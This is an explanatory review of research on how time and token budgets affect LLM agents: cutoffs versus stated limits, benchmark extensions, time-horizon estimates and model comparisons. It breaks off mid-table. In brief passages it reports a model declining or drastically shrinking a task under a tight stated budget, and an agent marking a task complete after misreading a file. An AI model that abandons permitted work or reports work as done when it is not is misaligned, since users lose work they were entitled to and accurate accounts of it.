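# Do time and token budgets make LLM agents stop early and search too little?

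## What budgets do agents work under, and how could a budget cut their work short?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web search and reading the results. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, manages how much of the history the model receives, and enforces limits. Agents usually work under a budget, which may be set in minutes, tool calls, dollars or tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

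Budgets are meant to keep agents from wasting time and money. *Setting Limits* (UK AISI), a page in the manual for the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, mentions models that get stuck on a task they have no realistic prospect of finishing, and commands that hang forever. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) adds that an unattended agent can retry an unreliable test all night, running up a bill that its owner discovers only when the invoice arrives. But a limit can also stop useful work, and an agent that knows about a limit may do less than it could have done. Most of the evidence on whether this happens dates from 2025 and 2026.

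### How a run proceeds, and what can end it

A run starts with a prompt that describes the task. The model reasons in text and writes a tool call. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and writes its next call. Each pass through the model is one turn. This continues until the agent submits its work or the harness ends the run.

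Anthropic's *Task budgets*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a short example in which Claude audits the security of a code repository. Claude uses 5,000 tokens on thinking and on a command that checks the project's dependencies, and the command returns 2,800 tokens of output. It uses another 4,000 tokens on a text search for risky code, which returns 1,200 tokens. Claude then writes a 6,000-token report and stops.

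Several limits can apply to an agent's run at once. A wall-clock limit includes the time that tools take. A token limit counts text over the whole run, whereas the context window is the most text that the model can take into account at once. A run can continue beyond the context window if the harness uses context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. Limits on turns or tool calls count steps, however long each one takes. A money limit converts tokens into dollars at the provider's prices. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, also distinguish the internal budget, which the model's own computation consumes, from the external budget that its actions commit, such as a purchasing agent's cash and warehouse space.

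For a model that only thinks and answers, more time is equivalent to more tokens. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this no longer holds when the model uses tools, because total time is then generation time plus tool time, summed over all the steps.

In an invented example, an agent has to fix a bug in a program whose test suite takes ten minutes. The harness allows 60 minutes, a million tokens, 100 turns and $10, and the model has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The prompt is 2,000 tokens long. In each turn, the model writes 1,000 tokens in half a minute and gets 2,000 tokens back. The agent spends its first two turns reading files, which takes almost no tool time, then edits the code and runs the tests in every later turn. The sixth test run starts at minute 54, and the harness ends the run at minute 60 with those tests unfinished.

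| Limit | Allowed | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 100% |
| Total tokens | 1,000,000 | 108,000 | 11% |
| Context window | 200,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens | 12% |
| Turns | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Money (at $2 per million tokens read, $10 per million written) | $10 | $0.28 | 3% |

From the token count alone, the agent would seem to have given up with nine tenths of its budget unused. On a different task, it could run out of tokens before it ran out of time. If every tool call immediately returned 15,000 tokens of text, the same agent would exceed its million tokens in the twelfth turn, about six minutes in. Total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns because the model processes the whole conversation again in each turn.

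The figure of 108,000 also depends on how tokens are counted. Anthropic counts each piece of new text once, which would put the invented run at 22,000 tokens. UK AISI's software counts everything by default but can count only what the model writes, which would put the run at 8,000.

Harnesses often set several limits and end the run when the agent reaches any one of them. One of the two harnesses in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allows 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds; the other has only the 2,400-second limit. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) also caps each response at 1,024 tokens and ends the episode if a response reaches the cap. Budgets vary widely in size. Lin and colleagues allow 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle, while *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 4 to 18 hours for each engineering task, and its best model used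 an average of 211 million tokens per task.

The effect of a cutoff depends on what the harness does next. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts any run over two hours as unresolved. UK AISI's software scores whatever the agent has produced by the cutoff, nearly always as incorrect. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) had agents label millions of records within 10 hours and 5 million tokens. It scored the answer file as it stood at the cutoff, so an agent that had saved a rough version early still got credit for it. The sessions Avilla describes only pause at their spending cap, which the developer can then raise.

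### The enforced limit and the stated limit

The enforced limit is the point at which the harness ends the run. The stated limit is the budget that the agent sees in its prompt or in a running countdown. A harness can enforce a limit without telling the agent about it. Anthropic's task budgets, by contrast, are stated but not enforced. Claude sees a countdown of the tokens left but can exceed the budget, which the documentation calls a "soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting imposes the hard limit by truncating any single response that grows too long.

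Some harnesses show the agent only how much it has used. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, the harness with the 120-command limit shows a running count after each command, because without the count agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

Write Y(e, s) for the score that an agent gets on a task, averaged over repeated runs, when the enforced limit is e and the stated limit is s. Let s = none if the agent reads nothing about a budget, and e = ∞ if no limit stops the run. The effect of tightening enforcement from e to a smaller e′, with the agent's information held fixed, is

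Y(e′, s) − Y(e, s).

The effect of telling the agent about a limit s, with enforcement held fixed, is

Y(e, s) − Y(e, none).

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this separation. Their agents repaired short Python programs. B was 1,532 tokens in the main set of tasks.

| Condition | Enforced limit | What the prompt adds | In symbols |
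|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | nothing | Y(∞, none) |
| Silent cap | B | nothing | Y(B, none) |
| Statement only | hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | "total budget of B tokens" | Y(∞, B) |
| Announced cap | B | "total budget of B tokens" | Y(B, B) |
| Placebo | B | an unrelated sentence of similar length | Y(B, placebo) |

The placebo controls for any effect of simply adding a sentence to the prompt. The effect of telling the model its budget is then Y(B, B) − Y(B, placebo). The ∞ is an approximation because a quarter of the baseline runs still hit the hidden ceiling.

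Sonthalia and colleagues changed only the enforced budget, e. They stated a 5-million-token budget in the prompt and enforced it through the harness, and 21 of 60 runs hit it. They repeated those 21 runs with the same stated budget but no enforcement, which compares Y(∞, 5M) with Y(5M, 5M). Some scores rose sharply and others stayed poor. Because they repeated only runs that had hit the limit, part of any change may be due to random variation between runs.

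Most comparisons of budgets are less clean. A benchmark that doubles its time limit will normally tell the agent the new time, so it compares Y(e, e) with Y(2e, 2e). If the score rises, the harness may have stopped fewer runs or the agents may have planned longer ones, and the two scores can't show which. Nabi and colleagues call enforcement and disclosure "entangled" for this reason. Often, sources don't even report e. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reviewed 61 published sources on five benchmarks and found that 69% documented no token budget, 77% no clock limit, and 93% no turn limit.

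### Four routes to an early end

A budget cuts work short most simply when the harness ends the run at an enforced limit while the agent is still working. Runs rarely end exactly at the limit. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, checks the budget only between steps, so one long tool call can carry a run past it. The harness of Nabi and colleagues blocks any model call projected to push the run over the cap, which leaves some tokens unused. It also forces a run to end after three replies without code, but that is not a budget cutoff, and a larger budget would not prevent it.

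An agent can also plan around the stated limit by choosing a smaller version of the task, skipping tests, or submitting while there is still time. Anthropic warns that in extreme cases, such as a countdown that starts at 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may decline the task, shrink it drastically, or stop with a partial result. The company advises developers who see this to raise the budget before looking for other faults.

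An agent may also stop early because it wrongly believes its budget is nearly gone. Anthropic's documentation describes one way this can happen. If a developer's program subtracts the tokens spent from the budget figure it sends, and also resends the whole conversation each time, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up earlier than the budget requires. The context window can mislead an agent in the same way. In its guidance for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that tracks how much of its window remains, Anthropic warned that the model might start to wrap up as the window filled. In a harness with compaction the run could continue, so Anthropic supplied a sample prompt to tell the model this.

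Agents also sometimes stop voluntarily, without a budget causing it. In one run by Sonthalia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of about 2.6 million records and received the first 49 lines, with a notice that more followed. It concluded that the file held 49 records, labelled those, and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left.

These routes make different predictions about the budget left over and about what happens when someone raises a limit.

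| Route | Budget left at the end | Raise only the enforced limit | Raise only the stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Almost none of the limit that ended the run | The run continues, and the score rises if the extra work is useful | The run still ends at the same point, unless the agent changes its pace |
| Planning around the stated limit | Anything from a thin margin to nearly all | No change | The agent attempts more and works longer |
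| Mistaken belief that the budget is nearly gone | Often a lot | No change | Perhaps a later stop; correcting the count removes the cause |
| Voluntary stop that the budget did not cause | Any amount, often most of it | No change | No change |

Unused budget alone doesn't show why an agent stopped. An agent that spent 1% of its tokens may have judged the stated budget too small for the task, or it may have misread a file. In *OWE-Bench*, 91% of trials ended with the agent's own final submission, and average use of the time limit ranged from 8% to 95% depending on the model. Cutoffs were therefore not the usual ending, but the other three routes remain possible. A single run can also combine routes, as when an agent skips its tests to save time and still hits the limit. Telling the routes apart requires experiments that vary e and s independently.

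### Premature termination and shallow search

Termination is premature if further work would have improved the result, whether the agent was cut off or chose to stop. To test for this, an experimenter can restore the state in which the run ended, let the agent continue several times with some extra budget Δ, and average the scores. If q is the score at the stop and q(Δ) is the average after the extra work, the run ended prematurely relative to Δ when q(Δ) > q. The result depends on Δ because two more hours may help where ten more minutes would not. More work can also make the result worse. McFadyen and colleagues saw models on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, reach a correct answer and then move away from it.

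An agent searches shallowly when it tries few distinct approaches, or abandons or accepts an approach after little testing. We can measure this by counting the distinct approaches in a run and the tests each one gets before the agent drops or submits it. This requires a rule for deciding which approaches are distinct, and the one McFadyen and colleagues used would work. A second model judged whether successive answers meant the same thing, and the harness ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row.

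Shallow search and premature termination can occur separately. Suppose all six edits in the invented run adjusted the same line of code, so the agent tried only one approach. The harness did cut the run off, but with another hour the agent might only have made more versions of the same edit.

Stopping early is the better choice when the extra budget costs more than the improvement is worth to the user. If the extra budget costs c and the user values a point of score at v, this is true whenever v × (q(Δ) − q) is less than c. Some runs have no prospect of success. Lin and colleagues tested a policy that ended a run once the model itself predicted that the task was impossible. It saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on runs that failed, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That trade might suit a company with thousands of cheap, interchangeable tasks, but probably not someone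 who needs one particular bug fixed.

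## How much failure comes from runs being cut off at the limit?

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues let agents built on 12 models work far past the usual limits on seven benchmarks and counted the runs that succeeded only with the extra budget. On hard mathematics problems and specialist exam questions, about a quarter of the runs that had failed at the usual budget later succeeded. On two software benchmarks that already had large budgets, only 1% to 3% of failed runs did.

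### Running agents past their usual budgets

The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Agents could run code on TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics). They had no tools on HealthBench (medical questions) or Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields). Each model attempted each task ten times.

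The team also reused runs from two UK AISI cyber benchmarks. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a small system and find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

The experiment combined three interventions: a larger token budget, context compaction and repeated submission. The budget was between 5 and 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment and up to 100 million in the cyber runs. The harness compacted the context once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Agents could submit up to 999 times, and after each attempt they received a prompt to refine their answer or try a substantially different approach.

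In half the runs, the harness only acknowledged each submission. In the other half, it told the agent whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. In both halves, a repetition guard ended any run in which the agent gave three equivalent answers in a row. On most benchmarks, the guard compared only submissions the agent made without using a tool in between.

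A run counted as solved from its first correct submission, even if the agent later submitted something wrong. If κ is the number of tokens at which a run first reached its best score s, the run contributes s to the score-budget curve at every budget of κ or more, and zero below that. One long run therefore shows what the score would have been at every smaller cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
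|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains between models was about as large as the average gain. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam may be somewhat too high, because the published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only those a model writes, while the curve also includes those it reads.

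When the usual budgets span a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. This often understates the effect of a cap on TerminalBench, because the benchmark's limits, which are on time and not tokens, reach 3.3 hours for the longest tasks but have a median of only 15 minutes.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes the same line of work, starts from a lower budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance by about 22%. These are probably relative increases, since McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of only 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam over a wider range of budgets.

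Cyber tasks had the most room to improve with more tokens. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Newer models usually gained more from a larger budget, most clearly on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A fixed cap can therefore understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's.

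### How many failures were cutoffs?

With feedback, 64.7% of FrontierMath runs had succeeded by 10 million tokens, up 11.9 points from about 52.8% at 1 million. So about 47.2% of runs had failed at 1 million tokens, and the gain equals a quarter of those failures. The table gives the same calculation for the other benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, along with how many of the runs that still failed at the extended budget had used up their tokens.

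| Benchmark (with feedback) | Failures at the usual budget that later became successes | Failures at the extended budget that had run out of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23% | 8% |
| TerminalBench | 3% | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1% | 1% |

The repetition guard ended the other failed runs. So with these very large budgets, most agents that failed had settled on a wrong answer with tokens left. TerminalBench is a partial exception, where all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. But some of the 39% might have failed with any budget.

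### Which intervention produced the gains?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the three interventions. Every run used compaction, so there are no runs without it for comparison. Compaction may have been necessary for some late successes, because it lets a run continue beyond the context window.

The effect of repeated submission is easier to see. The gain from a run's first submission to its best was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points. It was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. These gains overlap with the gains from larger budgets because every new attempt uses tokens, so the two can't be added together.

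HealthBench shows how far apart the two effects can be. Letting models resubmit raised their success rate by 14.2 points, but extending the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added almost nothing. Most of the improvement came within three submissions, which apparently fitted into the usual budget. (The 14.2 points also come from a cruder pass-or-fail version of the score.)

In an ordinary evaluation, the first submission ends the run. If an agent submits a wrong answer after 40,000 tokens and finds the right one on its fifth attempt after 300,000, a cap of 64,000 didn't cause the original failure, because the agent chose to submit before reaching it. This matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain. The 23% share is therefore an upper bound on the failures that a token cap would cause there if agents had only one attempt.

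An evaluator can also divide a budget among several fresh runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, the ten runs solved 61% of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for the single run. On FrontierMath, the ten runs did better only once the total approached 10 million tokens. Below that, the short runs ended too early for the extra attempts to compensate.

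### Why feedback seems to matter

According to AISI, more compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Agents can use the results to decide whether to continue and which attempt to keep.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the budget allows ten attempts. An agent with a reliable test succeeds 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), because it needs only one correct attempt and can recognise it. Without a test, it has to pick an attempt blindly, so its chance is still 20%.

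Some of the results fit this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, the harness's feedback raised the gain from repeated submission from 9.3 to 25.2 points. The feedback made no significant difference to whether agents eventually succeeded on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where they could already run code.

HealthBench fits this explanation less well. The harness reported how many points each answer earned, but this didn't significantly improve the models' chance of success either. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the grading may leave little room to improve, or that the harness may not suit the task. No experiment in the study changed only the agents' ability to check their work, so the explanation is plausible but rests on differences between benchmarks. The feedback also came from the answer key, which an agent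 doing real work wouldn't have.

### Why a fixed cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI compared the tokens that agents need with the time that skilled people need. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, it took the cheapest successful run by any agent. The results followed a power law:

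N(h) = a × hᵇ,

where h is the human time, N(h) is the number of tokens, a is a constant, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task taking a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent predicts. Even with b = 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, while the rule implies about a thousand times. The rule is best treated as a rough guide, since AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these figures. The true exponent may be higher than the fitted one, because long tasks that can't be solved within the cap never enter the data.

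To illustrate a fixed cap's effect, suppose an agent with unlimited tokens would solve 80% of tasks at every length. A one-hour task typically takes it 1 million tokens, and b is 0.85. Of its successful runs, a third need half the typical number of tokens, a third need the typical number, and a third need double.

| Human time | Typical tokens | Success with a 2.5 million cap | With a 10 million cap | With a 50 million cap |
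|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.3 million | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 3.2 million | 27% | 80% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 8.3 million | 0% | 53% | 80% |
| 48 hours | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 53% |

The agent is equally capable at every task length. The 2.5 million cap causes the whole decline on longer tasks and makes the agent seem unable to do half a day's work.

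In real results, the same decline can also occur because longer tasks are often harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, allows 500 steps per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take 163 minutes or more. It may have run out of steps on the longer tasks, or they may have been too difficult, and only runs with a larger limit could show which.

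AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six cyber tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the cap had caused its earlier failures on that task.

Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all six tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens, considerably fewer than the rule of thumb implies for tasks of that length. The number of tokens needed for tasks that take people a given amount of time can apparently change as models improve, so a cap that prevents one model from finishing the longest tasks may not prevent the next model from doing so.

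### Unfinished runs and the time horizon

When a run reaches its cap, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. Jiang, Fang and Yu illustrate this with single responses to mathematics questions in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026). They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same question repeatedly with a cap of 4,096 tokens. One response reached the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer after 3,032. A third was still testing prime numbers at the cap. Statisticians call the third response censored because we know only that its full length exceeds the cap.

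Suppose 100 runs produce 60 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and the other 30 runs hit the cap. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a success rate of 60%, which is accurate for this budget but may underestimate what the agent could do with a larger one. Leaving them out gives 86%, which is probably too high because runs on easy problems tend to finish first.

A censored fit keeps the unfinished runs but assumes nothing about how they would have ended. Each finished run contributes the probability of finishing at that length with that result. Each unfinished run contributes the probability of still being unfinished at the cap. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood:

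L = ∏ f(Tᵢ, result) × ∏ S(C),

where the first product covers the finished runs, the second covers the unfinished ones, Tᵢ is the length of run i, C is the cap, and S(C) is the probability of lasting beyond it. Choosing the model that makes L as large as possible then gives the chance of a correct answer at any budget up to the cap. Estimates beyond the cap would need further assumptions. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, with the number of interactions needed for success in place of response length.

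AISI uses "token-censored success rates" to estimate time horizons. The phrase suggests that, for each budget, AISI counts a run as a success only if the agent solved the task within that many tokens. It then fits a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β ln h)),

where p(h) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time h, and the fit determines α and β. The 80% time horizon is the value of h at which p(h) is 0.8, or e^((α − ln 4)/β). AISI's fit also includes a penalty on extreme values of the coefficients, which could otherwise arise when a model solves nearly every task. Repeating the fit at different budgets gives a different horizon for each.

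Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated frontier horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The higher cap also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper among models released over the past year.

AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

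If running out of tokens were the only obstacle, then under the power law a cap 20 times as large would allow tasks roughly 20 times as long with b = 1, and roughly 72 times as long with b = 0.7. The horizon at the frontier grew only sevenfold, which suggests that agents also fail on longer tasks for reasons that more tokens don't remove.

But the estimate of 14 hours is uncertain. In AISI's earlier description of the suite, the longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined results from 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes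 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Does a rising curve show that agents behave differently?

A rising score-budget curve can show that the cap lowered the score without showing that it changed how agents worked. McFadyen and colleagues compute every point on a curve from the same runs. If an agent solved a task after 6 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million, even though the agent did the same things up to the 5-million mark in both cases. The difference corresponds to Y(e′, s) − Y(e, s), the effect of enforcement alone. It doesn't measure whether an agent would have planned a smaller job or stopped sooner under a tighter stated limit.

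Running the agent from the start at each budget can give a different curve. METR (2026) points out that the two methods agree only if the agent's actions depend on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to happen. People approach a one-day job differently from a one-week job, but METR says it is unclear how large this effect is for agents.

For instance, an agent that expects to have 10 million tokens might spend the first million reading documentation, so its curve would show a score of zero at 1 million. If it had known that it had only 1 million, it might have tried a quick solution and succeeded, or it might have given up. The curve could therefore overstate or understate how much a limit lowers the score when the agent knows about it.

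The scoring rule also affects how much a cap seems to matter. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best submission, so their measured success rates could never fall as the budget grew. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. Getting the full gain from a larger budget therefore requires being able to recognise the best answer among several.

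### Limits on clock time

The same distinction applies to time limits. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave agents using ten open-weight models 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a predictive model for each of four data-science competitions, with separate runs at each limit. The harness stopped any agent that reached its limit, and a run that went over time counted as a failure even if it had already produced a submission file.

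In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the score never got worse as the time limit rose. If time had no effect, this would happen by chance in about 7, so longer limits seem to have helped. But the improvement could be small: on a task of forecasting visits to shops, the best model's error fell by only 2% when it had five times as long.

We can't learn much about cutoffs from these scores, because each is the median of five successful runs and leaves out any that timed out. The instructions also changed with the time limit. At 1,200 seconds they directed agents towards XGBoost, a machine-learning method, and that advice may explain some of the improvement.

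*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested different deadlines on the same set of answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, and could reason before it answered. The system rejected any sample whose answer came too late. The model answered 1,200 cases under a prompt that allowed 60 seconds, and the researchers then compared the recorded arrival times with shorter deadlines. Any change in the score therefore came from the deadline alone.

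With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers arrived in time. On a scale where correctly accepting a good sample earns 1 point, these answers were worth an average of 0.05 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late answers were worth 0.25 points more than rejecting it. The model used no reasoning tokens in 96% of the on-time answers.

Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of all answers gives a predicted gain of 0.073 points per decision. The actual gain was 0.023, because the deadline mostly removed the valuable answers. In a repeat with 300 new cases, late answers were again worth more, though the ratio was closer to three to one. Both tests used single decisions in a simulation, and the ratio could be quite different for agents that work over many steps.

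A busy server can make otherwise successful answers miss a fixed deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU with a 45-second deadline. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of the answers that involved reasoning were valid and on time. With 56 requests, the server generated each answer at about half the speed, and the share fell to 1.4%.

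## Does telling an agent its limit change how it works?

Telling an agent its limit can change how it works, but the effect depends on the model and the task. In November 2026, Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 designed better aircraft when told it had eight hours than when told it had four, although most of the eight-hour runs ended within four hours. That month, Nabi and colleagues found that coding agents repaired no more programs when told their token budget than when given an unrelated sentence.

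### How six models used shorter and longer limits

Cole and colleagues' benchmark, OWE-Bench, comes from Mercor, a commercial firm that hires specialists through its own platform (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026). Its 26 tasks include designing an electric aircraft, forecasting storm surges and speeding up database software. A score of 0 means the agent's work is no better than the starting solution it received, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. No score marks a task as finished, so the agent has to decide when to stop. Mercor rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well, which left plenty of room for improvement.

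Cole and colleagues ran six models on every task at seven fractions of the task's normal time limit, from 1/128 to 1/2, with four attempts per task at each fraction. They compared these runs with eight attempts per task at the full limit, which ranges from 4 to 18 hours. At 1/128, an eight-hour limit becomes less than four minutes. The instructions always gave the true limit, and the harness stopped any run that reached it and sent the work for grading as it stood.

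The table gives each model's average score at five of the limits and, in brackets, the share of the time limit it used. Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checks the clock only between turns.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 (88%) | 14.3 (82%) | 34.1 (86%) | 43.5 (87%) | 54.6 (86%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 (106%) | 21.1 (100%) | 32.3 (99%) | 38.6 (98%) | 44.2 (95%) |
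| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 (60%) | 9.5 (67%) | 21.4 (72%) | 31.6 (75%) | 41.6 (75%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 (106%) | 17.7 (100%) | 32.1 (99%) | 37.2 (98%) | 41.2 (95%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 (103%) | 3.3 (88%) | 6.4 (81%) | 9.2 (80%) | 11.8 (74%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 (92%) | 4.1 (81%) | 8.7 (68%) | 9.6 (60%) | 12.4 (56%) |

The two GPT models kept working until time ran out under almost any limit. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of the time allowed, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. If Opus had stopped whenever it judged the work good enough, its share should have fallen steeply as the limit grew, because a one-hour job fills a one-hour limit but only an eighth of an eight-hour one. The steady shares suggest that the Claude models planned their work around the limit.

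GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used a smaller share of the limit as it grew, but they still worked far longer. DeepSeek's average time at the full limit was nearly 80 times its average at the shortest.

The ranking of the models changed with the limit. GPT-6 Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one-eighth of the full limit. Fable caught up at a quarter and led by 10 points at the full limit. Sol scored 26.6 and Opus 14.4 at one-eighth, but they were level at the full eight hours. Running this benchmark only with one-hour limits would therefore make Sol look like a much better engineer than Opus.

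Part of the reason may be how the models spend their time. The GPT models often start a long computation in the background and keep working while it runs. In a typical run at the shorter limits, the GPT models spent 93% to 99% of the time on their own reading and writing, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. The same wait takes up a larger share of the time when an agent has only a few minutes.

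The comparison also depends on the unit of the budget. At the full limit, Fable used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and Astra used 89 million. Astra scored higher than Fable at every token count that Astra's runs reached. Fable overtook it only by using more tokens than Astra used at any limit.

These habits may not carry over to later models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) already tests a newer version of Astra.

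### How much of the gain comes from the stated limit?

Each time the limit doubled, the enforced limit e and the stated limit s doubled together. The gain is therefore Y(2e, 2e) − Y(e, e), which we can split in two:

Y(2e, 2e) − Y(e, e) = [Y(2e, 2e) − Y(2e, e)] + [Y(2e, e) − Y(e, e)].

The first bracket is the effect of telling the agent that it has twice as long. The second is the effect of letting it run for twice as long without telling it. The second bracket is zero if no run at the shorter limit reaches that limit, because the extra time would go unused.

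This was true of both Claude models at half the limit, where the harness stopped none of either model's 104 runs. Going from half the limit to the full limit raised Opus's score by 10.0 points (95% interval 7.3 to 12.5) and Fable's by 11.1 (7.4 to 15.2). Apart from random variation between runs, those gains must come from what the models read about their time.

For the GPT models, the two effects are harder to separate. The harness stopped 90% of Astra's runs at the shortest limit and 14% at half the limit, so some of Astra's gain could come from fewer cutoffs. But in most of its runs at half the limit, Astra submitted just before time ran out, which is also planning around a stated limit, though with less time to spare than the Claude models leave.

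### Telling Opus that it has longer

Cole and colleagues studied the effect more closely by running Opus many times on two tasks. In the aircraft task, the agent starts with a working design, a catalogue of parts and the autopilot's code. It can make twelve test flights. A private simulator then flies the submitted design in 34 conditions that the agent hasn't seen. In the storm-surge task, the agent forecasts water levels along a coast.

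The instructions gave the time as a maximum and did not ask Opus to work for a set duration. The harness enforced the limits, but no run reached its limit.

| Task | Stated limit | Average time worked | Average task reward (0 to 1) | Gain over the previous limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | 4 hours | about 1.2 hours | 0.43 | – |
| Aircraft design | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 0.55 | 14.3 |
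| Aircraft design | 16 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.62 | 10.8 |
| Storm-surge forecasting | 4 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.47 | – |
| Storm-surge forecasting | 8 hours | 3.4 hours | 0.54 | 7.1 |

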